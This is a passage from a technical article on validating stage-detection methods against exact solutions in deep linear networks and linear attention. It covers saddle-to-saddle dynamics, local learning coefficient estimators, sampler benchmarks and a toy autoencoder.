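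These times can serve as ground truth, but a detector may mark a different event, such as the steepest part of each drop in the loss. The loss is half the sum of (*s* − *a*)² over the modes, and a mode's contribution to it falls fastest when *a* = *s*/3. The strongest mode reaches this point 0.09 before it reaches half strength, the middle one 0.17 before and the weakest 0.35 before. With a tolerance of 0.3, a detector that correctly found the steepest point of each drop would still miss the reference time for the weakest mode.

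The drops also differ in size. In the well-separated case, the loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then 0.5, then zero. The steepest rate of fall is proportional to *s*³, so it is 64 times greater for the strongest mode than for the weakest. In a noisy run, a detector could easily miss the weakest mode's drop.

### When two modes make one stage

Now suppose the singular values are 2 and 1.9 and both modes start at 0.001. The modes reach half strength at times 1.90 and 1.99, a gap of 0.09, while each rise takes about 1.1. The fractions of the two modes that the network has learned never differ by more than about 9 percentage points. No detector could reasonably report two stages, because there is no time when the network has learned one mode but not the other.

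Smaller initial weights would in principle separate these modes too, but the starting strength would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ to keep the two rises from overlapping. Modes with equal singular values, such as the canary-salmon and oak-rose modes, transition at the same time if they start at the same strength, however small it is.

The number of stages therefore depends on the counting rule as well as on the solution. The next table applies three reasonable rules to the same curves from the exact solution. One groups modes into a single stage when their 10-to-90% rises overlap. Another counts the peaks in the rate at which the loss falls. The third also counts these peaks but ignores any less than 5% as high as the tallest.

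| Singular values and start | Modes | Groups of overlapping rises | Peaks in the loss rate | Peaks above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 from 0.001 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 1 from 0.000001 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1.9 from 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with an exact solution, the tester has to define what counts as a stage before running the detector. Otherwise the same output could be scored as perfect under one rule and as a false alarm or a miss under another.

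The number of transitions a detector finds also depends on which ability it tracks. In the example with living things, the prediction that a salmon flies is a sum of contributions from three modes. Learning what all the items have in common raises it to 0.25, and learning to separate animals from plants raises it towards 0.5. It returns to zero only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations. The prediction that a salmon grows depends only on the strongest mode, so a detector that tracked it would find one transition in the same run.

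### The same modes without stages

A network with a single weight matrix learns the same modes and ends at the same solution, but each mode follows a simpler equation:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = s-a, \qquad a(t) = s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

The second formula assumes a start at zero. Progress is fastest at the beginning and slows steadily, with no plateau. Every mode reaches half strength at 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. If the inputs were not whitened, some combinations would approach their targets faster than others, but all would still do so exponentially.

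The single-layer network is therefore a useful null case. Its training has no stages, even though the data contain three distinct modes and the network learns all of them. If a detector reports three boundaries, they come from something other than a change in the course of learning.

A logarithmic time axis can make a stage appear where there is none. The exponential curve reaches 10% of its final value at 0.105τ and 90% at 2.3τ. If τ is 1,000 passes, the curve on a logarithmic axis looks flat for the first hundred passes and then rises in an S shape, much like a mode in the two-layer network. A detector that works on logarithmically spaced checkpoints should therefore also be run on a single-layer network.

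### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus of the two-layer network come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. One saddle point is the state with all weights at zero. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so neither layer changes when all the weights are zero.

In the equation for a single mode, *a* stops changing at 0 and at *s*, so three modes have eight resting points. Seven are saddles, and the eighth, where all three modes are learned, is the minimum. Starting from small weights, the network with singular values of 4, 2 and 1 passes close to only four of them. It begins near the saddle where no modes are learned, approaches the one where only the strongest is learned, then the one where the two strongest are learned, and ends at the minimum. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

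Every mode grows from the start, even during a plateau, so no separate event is needed to set off the next transition. The weakest mode in the example doubles about every 0.35 time units, and from 0.000001 it needs about 17 doublings to reach 10% of full strength. For most of that time, it is too small to affect the loss. A stage boundary in such a run therefore marks when a mode's growth becomes visible, which is well after the growth begins.

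Saxe and colleagues note that a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes. With two hidden units, the network in the example would go through only two transitions and would never learn the mode with a singular value of 1.

### Starting from random weights

Choosing aligned initial weights requires knowing the modes in advance, and nobody training a real network knows them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses a more natural initialisation, in which one layer is zero and the other is small and random. The analysis still assumes whitened inputs.

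They find that training has two phases. In the earlier phase, the network's internal directions line up with the modes while the loss stays flat. The time this takes does not depend on how small the weights are. In the later phase, the modes appear in order of strength, and a mode with singular value *s* switches on at about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2s}$$

where ρ sets the scale of the initial weights. For ρ = 0.000001 and singular values of 4, 2 and 1, this gives 1.73, 3.45 and 6.91. The half-strength times from an aligned start of the same size were 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The calculated times thus survive as a first approximation, which improves as the initial weights shrink.

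A single run can differ from it, because random weights give each mode a different starting strength. A starting strength ten times lower delays a mode by ln(10)/(2*s*), or 1.15 time units when *s* is 1. When two modes are close, chance can reverse their order. In the example with singular values of 2 and 1.9, the weaker mode would reach half strength first if the stronger one started at 0.0007 instead of 0.001.

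Modes with close singular values are also slow to align. Martin and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining misalignment that shrinks as *e*^(−2*gt*), where *g* is the gap between neighbouring singular values. For singular values of 2 and 1.9, the bound halves about every 3.5 time units. A network starting at 0.001 would have learned both modes within that time, so it may well learn a mixture of the two rather than one after the other.

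As the network and the number of modes grow together, the gaps between singular values shrink until the separate steps merge into one continuous transition. At time *t*, the network has learned the modes with singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2*t*). The formula for the transition times still holds, but any stage boundary in such a run would be arbitrary.

Martin and colleagues describe the loss as "a poor clock" for learning because so much can happen while it is flat. This makes detectors harder to score, since one that monitors the directions of the weights could correctly report a boundary during the alignment phase, when the loss shows no sign of one.

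### Large or unequal initial weights

The S-shaped curve also depends on small, balanced initial weights. If *D* is the constant difference between *p*² and *q*², the equation for an aligned mode becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{D^2+4a^2}\,(s-a)$$

When *D* is zero, this reduces to the earlier equation. When *D* is much larger than *s*, the square root is close to *D* throughout training, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate. With τ = 1, *D* = 20 and a starting strength of zero, the modes with singular values of 4, 2 and 1 all reach half strength between times 0.034 and 0.035. Large initial weights can remove the plateau even if the layers are balanced, because the modes then start partway up their curves.

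In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) derive the exact solution for a range of such starts. At one extreme, known as the lazy regime, the network's internal representation hardly changes and the learning curves are exponential. At the other, known as the rich regime, the representation changes and the curves are S-shaped. Both the overall size of the weights and the relative size of the layers help determine the regime.

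Their solution requires whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and the same imbalance between layers in every hidden direction. They show that a common way of choosing random initial weights approaches this last condition in very wide networks.

The original formula for the half-strength times fails in the lazy regime. A tester can still use the more general solution to calculate when the network learns each mode, but there are no separate transitions for a detector to find. The tester can vary *D* to produce a series of networks that learn the same task in progressively less distinct stages, and record the value of *D* at which the detector stops reporting them.

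### Gradient noise

Real training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds this noise to the mode equations, again assuming aligned and balanced weights.

Under noisy training, the network still learns the modes in order of singular value, but each takes longer, so the transition times calculated without noise are too early. In the team's experiments with a six-layer network and five modes, the sequence of plateaus remained visible despite the noise. The main predictions also held qualitatively in networks that were not aligned or balanced.

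The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. It is large only when the weights are sizeable and errors remain, so it is weak at the start, when the weights are tiny, and fades once the errors are gone. Random errors in the training labels would leave some noise at the end. A detector could use this noise as a signal other than the loss, but measuring it along each mode requires knowing the modes, which are unknown in an ordinary network.

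### Transitions without time

The loss function often includes a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) vary the strength of this penalty, β, and study the network at the end of training. As β falls, the solution gains one mode at a time, at values of β that they can calculate.

In a two-layer network with whitened inputs, a mode with singular value *s* and learned strength *a* contributes (*s* − *a*)² + 2β*a* to the loss. This is smallest at *a* = *s* − β if β is below *s*, and at *a* = 0 otherwise. The modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 therefore appear as β falls past 4, 2 and 1. Each grows continuously from zero, which physicists call a second-order transition.

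With three layers, the penalty term becomes 3β*a*^(2/3), which rises so steeply near zero that a very weak mode adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The lowest point of the loss then jumps from zero to half of *s* when β falls to (*s*/2)^(4/3), which is 2.52, 1.00 and 0.40 for the three modes. This is a first-order transition. A jump detector should find all three transitions in a series of best solutions for the three-layer network, and none in the two-layer series, where the strengths rise continuously from zero. Networks trained from small weights may not follow the three-layer series exactly, because training can get stuck at zero, which remains a local minimum.

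These results give critical penalty strengths, but a penalty also changes the learning times. In the two-layer mode equation, it has the same effect as replacing *s* with *s* − β. With β = 0.5 and an initial strength of 0.001, the three modes reach half of their final strength at 1.17, 2.44 and 6.21 instead of 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. The weakest mode takes almost twice as long, and one with a singular value of 0.4 would never appear. If a tester trains with the penalty but calculates the reference times with the unpenalised formula, errors in those times would be mistaken for detector errors.

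### The first escape in nonlinear networks

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) examine how much of this carries over to networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh. These functions are almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights behaves at first like a linear one. The theory covers the time a single-output network takes to leave the saddle at the origin.

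That time depends on how many layers start with small weights. In a chain of single weights without nonlinearities, if *r* weights start at a small value ε and the others stay fixed, each small weight *w* grows at a rate proportional to *w*^(*r* − 1), because its gradient has the other *r* − 1 small weights as factors. The table gives the time *w* takes to grow from ε to 0.1 when the constant of proportionality is 1.

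| Small layers | From 0.01 | From 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

In a two-layer network with small initial weights, making those weights ten times smaller delays each transition by a fixed amount, as in the solution by Saxe and colleagues. In a three-layer network, it makes the wait about ten times longer. Shrinking the initial weights to separate the stages therefore adds little training time in a two-layer network but can add a great deal in a deeper one.

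Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. The transition time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target, as long as the correlation is nonzero. The theory does not give the constant of proportionality, so they measured it in one condition and used it to predict the times in the others. The predictions closely matched simulated training, including on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A tester could use the formula to check how a detected transition moves when the initial weights change, but would have to measure the constant before predicting a time.

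A tester who builds five features into a single-output task cannot assume that a detector should find five stages. When the target contained several nonlinear features, they all contributed to one growing signal, and the network left the saddle only once. The linear case is easier to understand, because with a single output the correlation matrix has only one row and therefore only one mode. Other transitions may follow the first, and staged learning also appears in models such as linear attention.

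## Checking the local learning coefficient where its true value is known

Researchers can also use deep linear networks to test estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages. The true LLC is unknown in most networks and has to be estimated by random sampling, but in deep linear networks researchers can check the estimates against exact values.

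### How the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks

Suppose a network has a single parameter *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss is below a small tolerance ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The LLC is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second.

| Tolerance ε | Length of interval for *w*² | Length of interval for *w*⁴ |
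|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The interval for *w*⁴ shrinks more slowly because the curve is flatter at its minimum. Mathematicians call such a minimum degenerate, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

With many parameters, the interval becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at a minimum *w*\* as the number λ for which, as ε approaches zero,

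$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is often 1. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many of their parameters can change together without changing the output.

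The steepness of the curve affects only the constant *c*. For a loss of 100*w*², the interval is ten times shorter than for *w*², but the exponent is still 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. Such a change can alter measures based on curvature alone.

The LLC depends on the model as well as the task. In a one-parameter example from Lau and colleagues, *w* = 1 makes the model compute the identity function and *w* = 0 makes it compute a random lookup table. They mix the two functions using *w*⁸, which is very flat near zero. The lookup table has an LLC of only 1/16, while the much simpler identity function has an LLC of 1/2. A rise in the LLC therefore does not necessarily mean the network has learned something more complicated in the everyday sense.

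### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead moves the parameters around at random near *w*\* and records how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

*L*ₙ is the loss on *n* training examples. The average is over parameters drawn with a probability proportional to

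$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and the localisation γ controls how strongly it is pulled back towards *w*\*.

We can check the estimator by hand on the two one-parameter losses, *w*² and *w*⁴. Without localisation, the average of *w*² under the first loss is 1/(2*n*β), so the estimate is exactly 1/2. Under the second loss, the average of *w*⁴ is 1/(4*n*β), so the estimate is 1/4.

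β cancels out in both cases because each loss is a pure power of *w*. Real losses are more complicated, and β then sets the scale on which the estimator sees them. The usual choice is 1/ln *n*, because at that temperature the average loss agrees with a quantity called the free energy in its two largest terms. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400. The sampler then typically moves about 0.003 from the minimum of *w*² and about 0.04 from the minimum of *w*⁴.

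Localisation keeps the sampler from moving to a different minimum. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima. The next table shows what perfect sampling would give for the two losses with a million examples.

| Localisation γ | Estimate for *w*² (true value 0.5) | Estimate for *w*⁴ (true value 0.25) |
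|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 0.497 | 0.083 |

Strong localisation hardly changes the estimate at the ordinary minimum but cuts the estimate at the degenerate one by two thirds, because it stops the sampler from exploring the flat region. The same settings can therefore give an accurate estimate at one checkpoint and a badly wrong one at another.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, SGLD moves the parameters a little way down the gradient of the loss, pulls them slightly towards *w*\* and adds random noise. It calculates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

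The step size introduces another error. For the loss *w*² with a million examples and exact gradients, a step size of 10⁻⁶ gives an estimate of 0.52 and a step size of 10⁻⁵ gives 0.78. Above about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the sampler diverges. If the steps are very small, the sampler may not get far enough from *w*\* in the time available, which makes the estimate too low.

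No one has proved that this procedure works in a deep network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly far from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with *N* layers is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when *N* > 1. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the Gaussian pull towards *w*\* gives the same coefficient as a strict boundary around it.

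### Why a transition might change the LLC

The argument for using the LLC to find stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and favours those that fit the data. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. For a region whose best parameters have loss *L* and local learning coefficient λ, the free energy is approximately

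$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n + c$$

Suppose region A has a higher loss than region B but a lower LLC. With few examples, A can be more probable because it contains a larger volume of parameters that fit almost as well as its best ones. As *n* grows, the difference in *nL* grows faster than the difference in λ ln *n*, so B eventually becomes more probable. The most probable kind of solution therefore changes abruptly at a certain number of examples.

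If B had a lower loss and a lower LLC, and the constants were equal, B would be preferred however few examples there were, so there would be no switch. A switch to a solution with lower loss should therefore normally come with a rise in the LLC. If training follows the same pattern, a rise in the LLC could mark a stage boundary.

That last step is a conjecture, because *n* in the formula is the number of examples, not training steps, and gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point instead of comparing whole regions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every transition during training has a Bayesian transition between the same two kinds of solution behind it, but acknowledges that nothing requires the two transitions to coincide.

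### Exact values for deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues ran the first large accuracy test, on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Their LLC estimates closely followed the theoretical values, both at a known minimum and at minima found by training. But the formula for these values gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that a randomly generated minimum could have a higher LLC, so the theoretical values were only lower bounds.

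The formula is a 2024 result by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. It depends on the widths of the layers and on the rank *r* of the target matrix, which is the number of modes in the task. For a two-layer network in which every layer has width *d*, it reduces to

$$\lambda = rd - \frac{r^2}{2} + \frac{3(d-r)^2}{8}$$

plus 1/8 if *d* − *r* is odd. A network of width 100 has 20,000 parameters, so its LLC would be 10,000 if the loss curved upwards in every direction. The true values are much lower.

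| Modes in the task | Lowest LLC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 3,987.5 |
| 50 | 4,687.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 |

Hitchcock and Hoogland improved the test by generating minima whose exact LLC they could calculate. For the most degenerate minima, which they call special, every weight matrix starts with ones in the first *r* places on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The product of these matrices has the same form and serves as the target.

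Such tidy matrices would be an unrealistic test, so the program multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by random invertible matrices, chosen so that the changes between neighbouring layers cancel out. The target changes to match, but the LLC stays the same. To prevent numerical problems, the program lets the random matrices stretch or shrink any direction by at most a factor of about 1.65.

They also generated what they call generic minima, which are usually less degenerate. Each layer has its own random rank, with the 1s in random places. Results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi give the LLC from the ranks of all the products of consecutive layers. Calculating it requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited this part of the benchmark to networks with about 10,000 parameters. The special minima came from networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million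 parameters.

### How five samplers did

The benchmark compares SGLD with four alternatives:

- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gives each parameter its own step size, which is smaller if its recent gradients were large.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- SGHMC gives the parameters momentum, along with friction to slow them down.
- SGNHT is similar to SGHMC but adjusts the friction automatically.

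Each sampler took 50,000 steps from the known minimum, and the estimate used only the last 5,000. The datasets had a million examples, and γ was 1.

On the large networks, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD did best. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but these two stayed near zero over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Plain SGLD's average error was near zero only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. The advantage of the two adaptive samplers was less clear for networks with 100,000 parameters, and it was smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

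Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the sizes of the errors but don't state them in the text. They average signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The spread of the errors is therefore more useful than the average to someone with a single network.

They prefer RMSProp to Adam mainly because its failures are easier to notice. If the step size is too large, RMSProp quickly produces estimates far above the maximum possible LLC, which is half the number of parameters. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no obvious warning. This difference matters in ordinary networks, where the user doesn't have a true value to check against.

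For finding stages, the order of two LLC values matters more than their exact size. The benchmark measures the share of pairs that a sampler orders correctly. The two adaptive samplers again did better on the larger networks over a wider range of step sizes. They also began to order the pairs well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This supports the common practice of looking at changes in the LLC rather than its absolute value.

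However, the pairs come from networks of very different sizes. In the 10-million-parameter class, widths range from 500 to 2,000. By Aoyagi's formula, a two-layer network of width 500 with 50 modes has an LLC of about 100,000, and one of width 2,000 with 500 modes has an LLC of about 1.7 million. Ranking these two is much easier than detecting a small change between checkpoints of one network.

The ranking of samplers also depended on the kind of minimum. On the small networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. SGLD was accurate at generic minima but underestimated the LLC at special ones, while the two adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain the overestimates or test whether they persist in larger networks. If training moves from more degenerate parameters to less degenerate ones, such overestimates would exaggerate the rise in the LLC.

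They also tried RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on a small four-layer transformer language model. It gave similar LLC curves for an attention head across step sizes, whereas plain SGLD did not. This is evidence only that the estimates are stable, because nobody knows the true LLC of an attention head, and a sampler could produce the same wrong estimate at every step size.

Deep linear networks also lack one kind of degeneracy. At their minima, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. In general, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, the loss *w*⁴ has one direction leading away from its minimum, but its LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. A sampler could therefore do well on every deep linear network and still fail at a minimum as simple as that of *w*⁴. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to take this into account when applying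 the results to other networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) extends the theory to three-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This may eventually provide a benchmark closer to ordinary networks.

### An autoencoder with more features than dimensions

Chen and colleagues studied a small nonlinear network for which they could calculate some LLC values. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input has six features, only one of which is active at a time, and the network has to squeeze them into two dimensions:

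$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each feature has a vector in the plane (a column of *W*) and a bias (an entry of *b*). With more features than dimensions, the vectors can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. Negative biases remove some of the interference.

Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth feature. In a 6-gon, the network represents all six features. In a 5⁺-gon, the network still ignores the sixth feature but always outputs its average value, 1/12. They list 18 families of critical points for six features.

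For these three polygons, the LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, 12 in *W* and 6 in *b*. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the 6-gon and an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow can also move in two dimensions and its bias can change without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. The 5⁺-gon doesn't have these three extra free directions because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have zero length.

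| Critical point | Loss | True LLC | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high. Each estimate averages up to ten chains, where a chain is one run of the sampler. If the differences between chains are roughly Gaussian, estimates from one chain at each point would be higher for the 5-gon than for the 6-gon about one time in ten. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same true LLC, but their estimates differ by 0.9, which is more than half the true difference between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

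Chen and colleagues could not calculate the LLC of the 4-gons, which dominate most of the training runs, because the loss is not smooth enough there. Their estimates for the 4-gons range from 0 to 6.2 and rise as the loss falls. However, they used smaller steps for the 4-gons with higher loss, and a sampler with smaller steps may not spread out fully, which could have produced some of the low estimates.

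The known LLC values do allow a test of the free-energy formula. The next table compares the free energies of the 5-gon and the 6-gon. The comparison includes a constant *c*, which Chen and colleagues calculate from the prior (the learner's initial preference for small weights).

| Examples *n* | Free energy of 5-gon | Free energy of 6-gon | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 5-gon, by about 34 to 1 |
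| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | neither |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | 6-gon, by about 39 to 1 |

In samples from the actual Bayesian posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Leaving out the constant would move the predicted switch to about 445. This is good evidence for the formula in a case where everything could be calculated in advance.

Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder with stochastic gradient descent, starting near a 4-gon. The loss plateaued at the values calculated for the critical points and dropped suddenly between plateaus. In one common sequence, the network went from a 4-gon to a 5-gon and then to a 5⁺-gon. The estimated LLC jumped each time the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

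But they never saw the network go from a 5-gon to a 6-gon during training, although they had predicted that Bayesian transition well. They suggest that it may happen too rarely to observe. For two of the transitions they did see, they could not establish whether a matching Bayesian transition exists. The free-energy formula therefore does not reliably predict which transitions will occur in training.

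### From accurate values to real boundaries

The deep linear benchmark tests an estimator's accuracy only at minima. Most checkpoints in a training run are not at a minimum, and the LLC isn't defined at a saddle point, because the loss can fall further nearby. An estimator that is accurate at minima may therefore still produce a misleading curve over training.

Weak localisation can make the estimate of the local learning coefficient negative. Suppose a single-layer network has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (1 − *w*)². Training moves *w* smoothly from 0 to 1, with no stages. At each checkpoint, the sampler starts at the current *w*, but weak localisation lets it move to the minimum. The loss there is lower than the loss at the checkpoint, so the estimate is negative. The table gives the estimates for a million examples.

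| Weight at the checkpoint | Loss | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −723 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −6.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A true LLC can't be negative. The estimate rises only because the loss falls, so the curve is little more than the loss curve inverted. Chen and colleagues had the same problem at their most degenerate critical points, where some estimates were negative because the sampler had escaped to a solution with lower loss. At a known critical point, they could correct this by reducing the step size and discarding the chains that escaped. During training they couldn't predict which critical point the network would reach, so they kept the settings fixed.

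| Setting | Estimates at known critical points | Estimates during training |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.0000005 to 0.00005, chosen by hand | 0.001 |
| Sampling steps | 10,000 | 500 |
| Localisation γ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Examples | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The accuracy in the earlier table therefore doesn't apply to the curves, which come from steps at least 20 times larger. The falling loss could be causing some of the opposing staircase by affecting the estimate.

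The autoencoder does allow a test of the boundaries, because the arrows show when one polygon turns into another. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated LLC jumped at every transition in the individual runs they show, which is encouraging for recall. They chose those runs because each contained a transition, so the runs are weak evidence about how often the estimate jumps without one. They also measured the LLC every 30 epochs (passes through the data) and smoothed it over six measurements, which blurs the time of each jump. The loss showed the same transitions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the LLC can reveal a boundary that the loss doesn't.

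A deep linear network would allow a stricter test, in which the detected boundaries are scored against the calculated transition times. No published study appears to have done this. Corlouer and colleagues came closest by predicting when a four-layer linear network would learn each mode, but they used the noise in training instead of the LLC.

Aoyagi's formula suggests that the LLC might do poorly on such a test. One example is a two-layer network with three inputs, three outputs and three modes to learn. Between transitions, as Martin and colleagues describe, it stays near a saddle where it has learned only the strongest modes. That saddle would be a minimum if the task contained only those modes, and the formula gives the LLC for that simpler task.

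| Modes learned | LLC with 3 hidden units | LLC with 7 or more hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With three hidden units, the LLC rises as the network learns the first two modes but not the last. With seven or more, it doesn't rise at all, even though the network can learn the three modes at clearly separate times. Three jumps in the wider network's LLC curve would probably come from the sampler moving to lower loss, and the loss curve would contain the same information.

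These values are only a stand-in for what an estimator would return near a saddle, so the experiment is still worth doing. It should include a single-layer network as a null case, to show how much of the curve comes from the falling loss alone. It should also vary the sampler and step size, since a boundary that moves when the sampler changes is unlikely to be a property of the network.

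## Linear attention: in-context regression with a solvable training path

A detector that works on deep linear networks may still fail on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Linear attention is closer to a transformer because it keeps the central component and leaves out one operation. Researchers can still calculate how many sudden drops in loss to expect when training it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for in-context linear regression in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, and found that the number of drops depends on how the network stores its weights, even when the task and the final solution are the same.

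### Three pairs and a query

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In the regression version, the input is a list of pairs (*x*, *y*) followed by a new *x*, called the query. Each *y* equals *w* · *x*, where *w* is a hidden task vector that is the same for every pair, and the network has to predict *y* for the query.

| *x* | *y* |
|---|---|
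| (1, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 6 |
| (1, 2) | ? |

The third pair shows that the first entry of *w* is 3, and the first pair then shows that the second entry is 2. The missing value is therefore 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

Every training list has a new random task vector. The vectors average to zero, so memorising any one of them doesn't help, and the loss falls only when the network gets better at using the examples.

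The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Λ, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue λ. (In this section, λ always means a variance and not a local learning coefficient.)

### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer compares the query with each *x* in the context and uses the resulting scores to weight the *y* values. For this task, the prediction of a linear attention layer with one head reduces to

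$$\hat y = \frac{v}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,\left(x_n^{T}U x_q\right)$$

where *N* is the number of pairs and *x*<sub>q</sub> is the query. The matrix *U* determines how the layer measures similarity, and the value weight *v* scales the result. A layer with several heads adds up several such predictions. An ordinary transformer would first pass the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

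In the example, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and their mean squares are 2 and 2/3. If *v* is 1 and *U* divides each coordinate by its mean square, the query's scores with the three context inputs are 3.5, −2.5 and 1, including a negative score that a softmax could not have produced. The prediction is then (5 × 3.5 − 1 × 2.5 + 6 × 1)/3 = 7, which is correct.

Each term in linear attention multiplies a *y* and an *x* from the context by the query, so the output is a nonlinear function of the input. A linear network that receives these triple products as its input can make the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence to apply the theory of deep linear networks.

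The layer uses the same *U* for every list, so it can't adjust to the spread of the inputs in a particular context. Training compensates by shrinking the prediction along each direction by a factor of

$$c = 1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}$$

where tr(Λ) is the sum of all the variances. If 2 and 2/3 were the true variances, a layer trained on three-pair lists would predict about 3.2 in the example instead of 7. The shrinkage disappears as the lists get longer, and the layer then performs ordinary least squares regression.

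### Merged weights: one drop

In a real transformer, *U* is the product of a key matrix, which transforms the inputs in the context, and a query matrix, which transforms the new input. Theoretical papers often merge the two and train *U* directly.

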